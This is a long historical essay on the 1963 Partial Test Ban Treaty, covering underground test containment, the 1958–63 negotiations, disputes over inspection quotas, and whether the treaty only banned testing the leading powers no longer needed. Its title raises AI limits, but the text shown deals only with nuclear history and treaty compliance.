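# The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty: Did the Nuclear Leaders Ban What They No Longer Needed, and Could AI Limits Do the Same?

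## What the 1963 treaty banned and how it came about

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal and continued for another three decades. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes the treaty as the first negotiated agreement to regulate the nuclear competition between Washington and Moscow, and counts 124 states among its parties. France and China never joined.

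From 1958 the negotiators worked on a comprehensive ban that would have ended all nuclear test explosions, including those underground. They gave up on it only in the last weeks before the signing. Why they settled for a partial ban and what they lost by doing so are still in dispute.

### What a test is for, and what changes underground

The CTBTO's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a nuclear test, roughly, as an experiment to find out how well a weapon works and how large an explosion it makes. The CTBTO is the international body preparing for the 1996 comprehensive test ban, which has not yet entered into force. The energy of the explosion is called the weapon's yield and is measured in kilotons or megatons, meaning thousands or millions of tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 13 kilotons.

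Some nuclear tests check whether a new design works, and others measure an explosion's effects on its surroundings. *Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a 1989 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes early examples of both. In 1946 American forces gathered more than 90 vessels in the lagoon of Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, and set off two bombs to study the damage to ships and equipment. In the next Pacific series, they tested new bomb designs. From 1951, testers in Nevada dropped bombs from aircraft, fired them from cannons, and hung them from balloons. Most of these were atmospheric tests, which are explosions in the open air that spread radioactive debris, or fallout, on the wind.

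Exploding a bomb underground can keep the debris in the ground. The first American underground test, in July 1957, did this only in part, because the device sat at the bottom of an open shaft. The Rainier test, on 19 September 1957, was a 1.7-kiloton explosion in a tunnel under a Nevada mesa. The testers wanted to know whether they could contain all the radioactivity and still collect the measurements they needed, and they did both. *The Rainier event*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the weapons laboratory that ran the test, calls it the first contained underground nuclear explosion.

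*Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the same 1989 report, explains how rock contains the blast. The explosion vaporises the rock around it and opens a cavity full of steam and gas. A shock wave pushes the surrounding rock outward. Once the wave has passed, the rock springs back and locks around the cavity like the stones of an arch, and this compressed shell closes the cracks through which gas might escape. The molten rock then collects at the bottom of the cavity and hardens, trapping most of the radioactive products. Testers drill back down to sample it and learn how the weapon performed.

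All this works only if the bomb is deep enough. American testers in the 1980s used a rule of thumb:

depth in feet = 400 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3)

with a minimum of 600 feet. A 150-kiloton test therefore needed a hole about 2,100 feet deep, and a bomb eight times as powerful as another had to go twice as deep. The original rule had 300 in place of 400. In October 1958 the laboratories tested a device, Blanca, at exactly that depth, and radioactive material broke through to the surface.

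Underground testing was slow and expensive. In the 1980s, when American crews had three decades of practice, a vertical hole still took six to eight weeks to drill, and a tunnel for measuring weapon effects could take a year of mining, with three shifts a day. Open-air testing had its own expenses, especially in the Pacific, where the United States had to ship everything to remote atolls. Still, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, treats underground testing as the more expensive method.

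Outsiders can also detect tests in the open air more easily than tests underground. An explosion in the open air gives off sound waves, electromagnetic signals and airborne debris that instruments can pick up from far outside the country. When the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing on 1 September 1961, American acoustic sensors registered the first explosion almost at once. An underground test that stays sealed produces mainly a tremor, which travels through the Earth in the same way as an earthquake's. In April 1961 Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told President John F. Kennedy that catching a small secret Soviet test would be a "matter of luck".

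### The terms

The treaty has a preamble and five articles, which the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reproduces in full. Under Article I, each party promises not to carry out a nuclear weapons test, or "any other nuclear explosion", in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and to prevent anyone else from doing so in places under its control. The underwater ban covers a state's own territorial waters as well as the high seas.

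The phrase about other explosions closes a loophole. In the 1950s and 1960s American officials hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. George Ball, the acting secretary of state, told Kennedy that the treaty had to cover such projects because, without further controls, nobody could reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* quotes his explanation.

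Article I of the treaty bans an explosion "in any other environment," including underground, only if it causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state that set it off. All other underground tests are allowed, though the treaty never expressly permits them. Debris may escape into the air as long as it does not cross a border, so the rule is easier for large countries to meet than for small ones. In 1970 an American underground test called Baneberry released a large amount of radioactive material into the air, which monitors tracked as far as the Canadian border. The United States stopped testing for seven months while it reviewed its methods.

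The second paragraph of Article I bars parties from causing, encouraging or taking part in banned explosions anywhere. A party therefore cannot help an ally test in the atmosphere, even if the ally never signed the treaty.

Any state may join, but only the three original parties had to ratify the treaty for it to take effect. Each of them can also veto an amendment, because amendments need a majority of all parties that includes all three. In 1988, six countries proposed amending the treaty to make it a comprehensive ban. They gathered enough support to force a conference, which met in January 1991, but the United States had made clear that it would block the change.

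The treaty has no end date. Under Article IV, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. This vague wording came out of the bargaining in Moscow. The White House needed a withdrawal clause to win over the Senate, and its negotiator arrived with a draft that tied withdrawal to nuclear explosions. The Americans could take that to mean tests by China, while the Soviets would take it to mean tests by France. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, refused any mention of explosions. Burr and Montford suggest he may have objected because the phrase implied that Washington was pressing Moscow to do something about China. The Soviets then proposed "extraordinary events", and the Americans accepted it.

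The treaty's five articles create no inspectors, monitoring network or supervising body, and no procedure for deciding whether a party has cheated. The three original parties act as depositaries, meaning they keep the documents and pass on notices. Each state has to watch the others with its own instruments. Two weeks after the signing, American officials were already discussing new monitoring stations in Scandinavia, East Asia and the southern hemisphere, along with satellites to detect explosions in space.

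### From Castle Bravo to the moratorium

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Its planners expected 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014); a State Department history puts the forecast at 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. It exploded on an islet in a coral reef and threw up enormous quantities of radioactive debris. In May, an American military analysis found that a ground-level explosion of this size contaminated some 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life. A 50-megaton Soviet test in 1961, the largest nuclear explosion in history, produced far less fallout because the fireball never touched the ground.

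Fallout from the Bravo test fell on inhabited atolls, and the Americans evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders. People on Rongelap, 110 miles from the explosion, waited two days to be evacuated. Fallout also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was 14 miles outside the official danger area and had received no warning. Washington had tried to keep the test quiet, but the boat reached port on 14 March with 23 sick men aboard. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The National Security Archive attributes his death to liver ailments that radiation may have made worse, while the Office of Technology Assessment attributes it to hepatitis, probably from the blood transfusions he needed.

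Scientists had known about fallout before Bravo, but now the public did too. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. Debris from a Soviet hydrogen bomb fell on Japan as radioactive rain. People worried most about strontium-90, a fission product that resembles calcium and lodges in bone. In 1959, according to the JFK Library, radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States. A 2001 government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have killed more than 11,000 Americans.

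Talks on a ban began at the United Nations in May 1955 but made no progress for three years, while testing continued. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. President Dwight Eisenhower, under pressure to respond, agreed with the British and the Soviets to have scientists first study whether a ban could be verified.

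Their Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer. It concluded that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The report left open who would staff the posts and how an international body would decide whether to hold an on-site inspection, in which outside inspectors would check whether a suspicious tremor was a test. Eisenhower was encouraged enough to offer, on 22 August, the day after the experts finished, to suspend American testing for a year if the others did the same, with negotiations to open on 31 October. All three countries hurried to test before the halt, and the United States carried out 13 tests in the last seven days of October.

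The moratorium that followed rested on public statements rather than a treaty and lasted almost three years. The negotiations stalled over inspection. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit that might have produced a deal collapsed.

### From the new tests to ratification

The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, with a series of tests that included the 50-megaton bomb. Kennedy ordered underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests from 25 April 1962. When his advisers told him that one of the atmospheric tests would take place in Nevada, he worried about photographs of a mushroom cloud and asked them to leave that test until the end of the series. The world's nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

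During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis left both leaders more willing to make a deal. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy accepting some inspections, but the two sides could not agree on how many.

Kennedy tried again in public on 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington. He called for an easing of the Cold War, announced new talks in Moscow, and promised that the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, and the Soviet press printed it in full. On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban covering only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, much like the offers he had turned down before.

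Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain met Khrushchev on 15 July. They raised a comprehensive ban first, but he ruled out even one inspection. The negotiators initialled the text of a partial ban on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Kennedy campaigned hard for public support and secured the military chiefs' conditional backing. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it came into force on 10 October.

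By then four countries had tested nuclear weapons: the three original parties and France, which held its first test in February 1960, during the moratorium. China and Israel were close. China exploded its first device on 16 October 1964, just over a year after the treaty took effect. Kennedy feared many more would follow, and in March 1963 he spoke of a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers.

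There are three rival interpretations of the treaty. The first is that the states with the most advanced nuclear programmes gave up a method of testing they no longer needed, since they could continue underground. The second is that the treaty was a compromise involving real sacrifice, in which alarm over fallout pushed governments towards a ban but disagreement over inspection kept them from a comprehensive one. The third is that the treaty was a way to hold back states with less advanced programmes, above all China, by banning open-air testing before they caught up.

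## The case that the leaders gave up what they no longer needed

The claim that the leaders banned a method they no longer needed has three parts. The first is that underground tests gave the leaders most of what open-air tests had given them. The second is that the states behind them had no such substitute, so the same rule would set them back far more. The third is that the negotiators banned open-air tests and allowed underground ones for that reason. Test records can roughly establish which states had a substitute. The motive is harder to prove, because a state may benefit from a rule it proposed for other reasons.

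The American Marxist Sam Marcy made an early version of the claim in *Behind the Test Ban Negotiations*, an article dated 26 July 1963. Negotiators had initialled the text the day before and the signing was ten days away, but he still wrote of the agreement as something that might come about. Marcy (1963) wrote that Washington "merely seeks to stop testing certain types which are no longer militarily useful", adding "at least for a while". He thought the main political purpose was to keep China from getting the bomb. Marcy was defending Beijing, which accused the leaders of protecting a monopoly, and he offered no evidence about what American testers could do underground. But American officials had been making some of the same calculations in secret for five years.

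### A lead worth freezing

In January 1958 the National Security Council, where the president meets his chief advisers on defence and foreign policy, set up a study of whether a halt to nuclear tests was technically feasible. The physicist Hans Bethe chaired the working group, whose members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, and which reported on 27 March. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* in its record of American diplomacy, though many lines remain secret.

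The group compared American and Soviet warheads by weight, since a lighter warhead of the same yield can ride on a smaller missile. It expected the United States to be ahead "in nearly all weight classes" by the end of 1958, but it expected that lead to shrink if testing went on. There is a practical limit to the yield a designer can get from a given weight, and the Americans were already close to it in heavy warheads. The Soviets had further to go and would probably improve faster. If both sides tested indefinitely, they would end up with comparable warheads, and the only difference would be who got there first. A halt would therefore favour whoever was ahead when it began. The group also advised against stopping before the end of Hardtack, the American test series planned for that year.

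Other officials used the argument. In a 1958 State Department paper, also published by the Office of the Historian, one reason given for a halt was that the United States still had "important advantages in weapons technology". That November, Bethe told Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, that the country had weapons of "every type in every yield". He thought American laboratories were better placed than Soviet ones to continue without tests because they understood more about what happens inside an exploding weapon. Burr and Montford summarise that conversation and a memorandum from about July 1962, in which Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, advised that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States.

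Bethe's group was much less sure than the line about weight classes suggests. Its members could not agree whether a halt would be a net military gain or loss for the United States. They thought the Soviets would already have warheads good enough for most of their major military needs, while the Americans still wanted much better light warheads, for the Polaris submarine missile among others, and could get them only by testing. American needs were also harder to meet, because an American submarine missile had to fly twice as far as a Soviet one to cover comparable territory. The group also expected spies to carry some American knowledge to Moscow over the years. And if the laboratories' staff came to believe that a halt was permanent, the weapons groups "would certainly deteriorate rapidly".

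A bigger difficulty in using this evidence to explain the 1963 treaty is that Bethe's group was studying a halt to all tests, including underground ones. A state that is ahead may want everyone to stop where they are, even if it has no substitute for the tests it gives up. The claim about an outgrown method requires evidence that the leader wanted to give up one kind of test and keep the other. Bethe's group does supply a possible reason for wanting that, since underground tests would keep the laboratories busy and their staff in place. McNamara's 1962 memorandum comes closer to such evidence, because he pointed out that a ban on atmospheric tests alone would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

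### The search for an underground exemption

The people who built the weapons had been asking for such an arrangement since 1958. That summer John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American nuclear weapons, gave the State Department a paper with two options. The United States could test underground without limit, or it could keep testing above ground as long as each superpower released no more than one megaton's worth of fission products a year beyond its test sites. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records senior officials' responses in mid-August. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said he had favoured the plan at first but now rejected it, because he did not think the Soviets would agree and he feared that a country which insisted on testing would lose its allies. Donald Quarles of the Defense Department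 called the plan rational, but thought the United States had given up that choice when it joined the Conference of Experts in Geneva.

Dulles then asked whether the military could do its necessary testing underground. Quarles, speaking for the military, replied that underground tests would give "some but not all of the information needed", since defensive weapons had to be tried above ground. This counts against the idea that the leaders had already stopped needing atmospheric tests. By then only one underground test, Rainier, had contained its debris completely. McCone also listed weapons that still needed work, including warheads to shoot down missiles. He complained that the Soviets would not discuss limits on things "in which they are behind and hope to catch up", such as the production of material for bombs. Critics later applied the same logic to the test ban.

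On 30 September, a month before the Geneva negotiations opened, the physicist Edward Teller discussed a test ban with State Department officials. Teller directed the Livermore laboratory, which was especially interested in small weapons and had several to test before the moratorium began. He argued that testers could hide an underground explosion by muffling it. According to Burr and Montford, he wanted a partial ban that exempted some underground tests, perhaps those "that could not be detected by the system" or those below a certain yield. A leading weapons designer was therefore asking diplomats to allow the tests his laboratory most wanted. Still, his proposal would have allowed small underground tests and might have stopped large ones, whereas the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests of any size if their debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

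An atmospheric ban also had backers outside the laboratories. On 17 November 1958 Senator Albert Gore urged Eisenhower to unconditionally stop all American atmospheric tests for three years and to negotiate a permanent treaty banning only atmospheric tests. The Office of the Historian mentions his proposal in a note to the diplomatic record.

McCone returned to the idea in early 1959. Data from the autumn's underground tests had persuaded American scientists, wrongly as it turned out, that the Geneva experts had greatly underestimated how hard it was to tell such tests from earthquakes. At a meeting on 30 January, which Burr and Montford summarise, McCone urged Dulles to seek a ban on atmospheric tests and leave underground ones legal until the two sides had settled how to verify a wider ban. Dulles refused again. He said that even if there were only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would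 accept a comprehensive treaty on American terms, public opinion required Washington to keep trying, or it would be blamed for the failure.

McCone backed away from the proposal in the meeting, but in early February he put it in writing in his *Letter From McCone to John Foster Dulles*. He wrote that the nuclear powers should stop atmospheric tests "forthwith" and work together on better detection, so that a later agreement could cover other tests. Until then they could test underground and in outer space "without restrictions". He argued that monitors could reliably detect atmospheric tests, and that ending those tests would remove the fallout issue, one of Moscow's best propaganda themes.

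McCone grouped outer space with the underground, which helps to show how he drew his line. Testing in space had not replaced testing in the atmosphere for anyone, but in 1959 nobody could yet police a ban in space or underground. His proposed line therefore followed the limits of detection. He may also have had a military motive, given what he had said the previous August about weapons still in development, but his written argument doesn't depend on one.

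In late March, while Dulles was in hospital, the other officials agreed on a fallback. If the Soviets kept demanding a veto over inspections, the United States and Britain would offer an atmospheric ban and joint research on detecting underground tests. Eisenhower made the offer on 13 April 1959. It covered tests up to an altitude of 50 kilometres, and further negotiations would widen its scope.

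Moscow turned the offer down and held out for a comprehensive ban. The refusal fits the claim about substitutes quite well. Every underground test before the moratorium had been American, so the Soviet Union was behind in this one technique, and Eisenhower was asking it to give up the only kind of testing it had practised. But the offer was Washington's second choice, made because the talks on a comprehensive ban had stalled. The later *Memorandum From McCone to the AEC General Manager* shows the same order of preference. American officials first wanted to find out whether a treaty could ban underground tests above a certain size. If scientists reported that this was not feasible, the American negotiator would seek an atmospheric treaty with no limit on underground tests.

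Two later documents that Burr and Montford describe come closer to showing a nuclear leader preparing a substitute for atmospheric testing in advance. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, McCone's successor, passed the laboratories' plans for new atmospheric tests on to Kennedy. The costlier underground tests would continue alongside them "to improve our techniques" in case atmospheric tests were banned. On 9 July 1963, days before the Moscow talks, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, questioned the advantages of an atmospheric ban. Kennedy told him the issue was settled because "such a ban is to the advantage of the U.S."

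Seaborg's letter is good evidence that the Americans expected a partial ban and practised for it. But the same letter shows that the laboratories were pressing to test in the atmosphere, which they would hardly have done if they no longer needed such tests. Kennedy's remark is too short to show what advantage he meant.

### What a ban would do to the states behind

Evidence from the same months of 1958 suggests that officials expected a ban to hold back other countries. Soviet diplomats had argued in the mid-1950s that a test ban would be a barrier to countries without nuclear weapons, since nobody could develop them without testing. In March 1958 Philip Farley, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, wrote on behalf of himself and two colleagues that the Soviets probably did see a ban as a "relatively cheap way of stopping or at least inhibiting" a fourth nuclear country. It could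 also help Moscow resist Chinese requests for weapons.

Farley was guessing at another government's motives, and he too had a ban on all tests in mind. Such a ban would stop a country that has never tested from doing so, but if underground tests stay legal, it can still test if it can pay for one and master the technique. In Washington in March 1959, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, warned that allowing any tests would leave a loophole for would-be nuclear powers, and he thought it unwise to let underground testing continue. If Macmillan was right, a government whose main purpose was to shut out newcomers would have wanted a comprehensive ban rather than one that exempted underground tests.

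Britain is the clearest case of a state that accepted limits after it had got what it needed. Its governments quietly resisted a test ban through the mid-1950s, although the British public favoured one, because they feared it would leave the country's weapons programme unfinished. By the summer of 1958 Britain had tested its first hydrogen bombs. On 2 July Eisenhower approved an amendment that loosened the Atomic Energy Act's limits on sharing American nuclear secrets, which allowed the United States to give Britain far more information about weapons. The next day he sent Congress an agreement under which Britain could also buy an American submarine reactor with ten years' fuel.

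At the mid-August meeting, Dulles said the British were inclined to go along with a halt in view of the new law. A week later, Eisenhower agreed to meet Macmillan's request for information on weapon design, which Macmillan wanted so that Britain could take its "proper station in the defense of the free world". Burr and Montford read Eisenhower's agreement as the step that assured British participation in the moratorium.

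Britain had never tested underground, so its substitute for testing in 1958 was American knowledge. The order of events suggests that a state that is behind may accept a limit if a leader compensates for what it loses, and that the leader may have to share some of its most closely guarded secrets to do so. The British case cannot explain why the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, because the halt that Britain joined in 1958 covered every kind of test.

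### Why good compliance may prove little

The dispute over the 1963 treaty raises a general question about why states comply with treaties. States keep most of the agreements they sign, even though they are seldom punished for breaking them. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, among them the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, found this encouraging. They argued that breaches usually result from vague wording, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that governments should treat them as problems to manage.

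In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that governments may comply with their treaties because they choose which treaties to write and avoid hard ones. They thought most treaties ask for only "modest departures" from what states would have done anyway. They compared the situation to a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestra's rehearsals by three quarters. She hears few wrong notes in either and decides that rehearsals are useless, missing that the orchestra with less practice may have switched to easier music.

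They call the size of that departure the depth of cooperation, and they use a model of two trading countries to show why depth matters. Each country would do best if it raised its own tariffs while the other kept them low. What deters cheating is the threat that the victim will go back to high tariffs for a while. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. With the numbers they chose, and tariffs starting at 100 per cent, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent. No threat, even one never to cooperate again, can protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

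Their examples include arms control. The first strategic arms agreement between the superpowers, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those under construction. The second agreement, in 1979, let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. They find a similar pattern in the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since most of the emissions cuts came before ratification.

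Downs and colleagues include the 1963 treaty in the chronology of American arms agreements at the end of their article. They ask what the parties to an agreement would have done without it, and suggest two rough ways to estimate this, which give opposite answers for the test ban. The first uses the situation at the time of signing. Kennedy had already promised in June 1963 to hold no atmospheric tests as long as others held none, so by this measure the treaty required almost no change from the United States. The second projects the recent trend. The superpowers had set off more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so by this measure a permanent end to atmospheric tests was a sharp break. The trend seems the better guide here, because Kennedy made his promise to get a treaty and could have taken it back if the talks had failed.

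The parties had a reason to comply besides the treaty being easy. After 1963 the United States kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff ready to resume atmospheric testing at short notice. The programme lasted until 1993 and cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. A Soviet atmospheric test would have been easy to detect, and the Americans could have responded by resuming their own. Downs and colleagues would expect a threat like this behind a treaty that requires states to give something up, and they count retaliation by individual states as enforcement, even without an international body to organise it. The spending also suggests that the United States still saw a use for atmospheric testing.

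Downs and colleagues do not claim that every well-kept treaty is shallow. They accept that some arms agreements, such as the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, required large cuts with little provision for enforcement, though they doubt the comparison is fair because the Soviet system was collapsing. Good compliance alone therefore does not show that a treaty required little. Their measure also describes what a treaty requires of its parties in general, while the claim about 1963 is that one rule required little of some states and a great deal of others.

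### A worked example

A few invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose a ban on atmospheric tests is worth 3 to each state if every state observes it, because there is less fallout and the arms race slows. The leader loses 1 by moving its tests underground, since it already has the tunnels, the instruments and the practice. The state behind loses 5 by making the same move. Overall, the leader gains 2 from the ban and the state behind loses 2, although both made the same promise.

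If the leader shared designs or test data, as the United States did with Britain, the loss to the state behind would fall from 5 to 2. That state would then gain 1 from a ban that includes it, so one might expect it to sign.

The state behind may still stay out, because most of the benefit of 3 comes from other states' restraint, which it enjoys whether it signs or not. Suppose the others' restraint is worth 2.5 to it and its own adds 0.5. If the others are going to stop anyway, it gets 2.5 by staying out and only 1 by joining.

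| Invented values | Ban that all observe | Cost of moving underground | Net result of joining | Net result of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0, because the ban collapses |
| State behind, without help | 3 | 5 | −2 | 2.5 |
| State behind, with help | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

The leader's last entry is 0 because its rival will not stop testing unless the leader does. The leader therefore gains 2 by signing and nothing by refusing, so it signs. It would sign even if the state behind stayed out. That state's continued testing might reduce the ban's value to the leader from 3 to 2.5, which still leaves 1.5 after the cost of moving tests underground.

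For the state behind, joining pays only if the cost of moving underground is less than what its own restraint adds:

cost of moving underground < 3 − 2.5 = 0.5

Help that cuts the loss from stopping tests to 2 is nowhere near enough. The leader would have to offer the state behind a good deal more, penalise it for staying out, or refuse to stop its own tests until that state signed. If the ban depended on that signature, the state behind would get 1 by signing and 0 by refusing, so the same help would be enough.

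The 1963 treaty could take effect without France or China, so each could expect the superpowers to stop the banned tests whether or not it signed. Kennedy offered France help that might have made its atmospheric tests unnecessary, but President Charles de Gaulle turned him down.

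## The case that it was a costly compromise over fallout and inspection

People who see the 1963 treaty as a compromise dispute the worked example's assumption that a leader loses little by moving its tests underground. They also deny that the leaders set out to keep underground testing. On their account, American and British leaders wanted to end all tests but could not agree with Moscow about inspection, so they banned the tests they could detect from outside Soviet territory. The ban prevented experiments that their generals wanted, and they accepted that loss partly because fallout had made open-air testing unpopular.

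### A comprehensive ban as the first choice

In *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, the historian Benjamin Greene (2006) concludes from government archives and private papers that Eisenhower strongly wanted an agreement to stop testing. Snead's (2008) review of the book summarises Greene's explanation of why Eisenhower failed to get one. Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission before McCone, opposed a ban and let almost no dissenting scientific opinion reach the president. Eisenhower began to hear from scientists who favoured a ban only after he created a science advisory committee in 1957. By then the experts disagreed so much that he could not form a coherent negotiating position. Greene also blames Eisenhower for not leading more decisively.

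Kennedy's first choice was also a comprehensive treaty. In late June 1963, American and British officials agreed that their negotiators in Moscow should try for one and make a partial treaty their "next object". McNamara had told colleagues in April that the United States would run a greater risk without a test ban than with one, even if inspection was imperfect.

A sceptic can answer that offering to stop all testing carries no risk if the other side is sure to refuse the conditions. Some evidence supports this. Burr and Montford describe a White House meeting in January 1959 where Eisenhower and his advisers doubted that Moscow would ever approve a "true agreement" and counted "propaganda mileage" among their reasons for supporting the moratorium. A good test of American sincerity is whether Washington reduced its demands as detection improved. It did, but slowly, and an error by its own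 experts delayed the reductions for more than three years.

### Why a small test could pass for an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, so the first movement at every seismograph should be a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and some instruments register a push first while others register a pull. A clear pull therefore shows that the event was an earthquake. If the event is small, the first movement may be too faint to detect against the ground's background trembling. Depth is another clue, because many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can bury a bomb, but measuring depth also requires clear records.

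Seismologists could therefore identify many events as natural, but some small, shallow ones might have been either natural or explosions, and someone would have to visit the site to find out. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* reports that the experts who met in Geneva in 1958 expected such events to prompt most demands for inspection. They thought their 170 control posts could locate most five-kiloton events to within about five miles, but identifying a one-kiloton explosion would take unusually favourable conditions and very quiet stations within 1,000 kilometres. When they made these estimates, they had seismic records from only one contained nuclear explosion, the Rainier test.

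### The Hardtack II mistake

Data from a test series called Hardtack II misled American scientists in the autumn of 1958. The Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests analysed the data and reported in December that far more earthquakes matched the signal of a small bomb than earlier estimates had suggested, which implied a need for more inspections. Eisenhower's science advisers published the gist on 5 January 1959, and the American delegation passed it to the Soviets, who called it a "diversion" and refused to reopen the technical questions. Dulles worried that Moscow would see "a breach of faith".

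The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists objected to the figures, and some Air Force scientists had doubts too, but the work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error. In the meantime, the overestimate shaped policy. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, told Eisenhower that inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 sites a year to have any real chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

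Kistiakowsky had another worry, which did not depend on the earthquake count. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, had calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, perhaps by a factor of 200. A 100-kiloton test might then look like a half-kiloton one. A ten-kiloton bomb would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and several officials doubted that anyone could dig one. But Bethe, who favoured a ban, confirmed the theory.

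American scientists looked for ways to repair the Geneva system. The Panel on Seismic Improvement recommended about 100 seismometers at each control post instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. In May 1960 an Air Force official startled his colleagues by estimating that 22 of the larger posts in the Soviet Union would cost between one and five billion dollars.

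In 1962 Project Vela, a Pentagon research programme, showed that earlier estimates of how many Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests were too high. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, puts the true number at a half to a third of the earlier estimate. Long-range detection instruments had also improved. When the American negotiator Arthur Dean landed in Geneva in July 1962, he reportedly said that international monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union might not be necessary. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Washington reminded him the same day that it had not decided to give up the stations or reduce the number of inspections.

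### Twenty inspections or three

The two sides came closest to a treaty in the spring of 1960. The United States had proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below about 20 kilotons, and the Soviets accepted on condition that the small tests also stop while scientists studied how to detect them. The two sides still had to settle the length of this pause and the number of inspections at the summit, which collapsed after the U-2 incident. They argued about the number of inspections for another three years.

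| Date | United States and Britain: inspections a year in the Soviet Union | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Number left open | None |

*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) explains that the Americans wanted one inspection for every five unidentified seismic events. Soviet scientists had said there were no more than 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections. The Americans thought there might be 100, which gave 20. By March 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections. It expected about 170 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, which is roughly the signal of a two- or three-kiloton explosion. According to the F.A.S. Newsletter, distant instruments could definitely identify 20 of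 these as earthquakes and find some evidence that another 75 were, which left 75 unexplained.

How much difference would four more inspections have made? Suppose a government hides ten tests among 75 unexplained earthquakes, and inspectors pick their sites at random from the 85 events. The chance of visiting at least one test is:

1 − (75/85 × 74/84 × 73/83 × …), with one fraction for each inspection

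Seven inspections give about a 60 per cent chance of catching at least one test in a secret series, and three give 32 per cent. If there is only one hidden test, the chances fall to about 9 and 4 per cent. Inspectors could do better with help from spies and maps, or worse if they reached the right place and found nothing. One American adviser in Geneva thought in 1959 that a visit had only a "very small" chance of success. Either seven or three inspections would probably have missed a single test but made a long secret series risky, so the gap between them looks small enough for a compromise. Kennedy authorised his negotiators to settle for five.

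Dean thought that with a very small annual quota, inspectors would never want to use their last visit in case something more suspicious happened later in the year, so two or three inspections would really amount to one.

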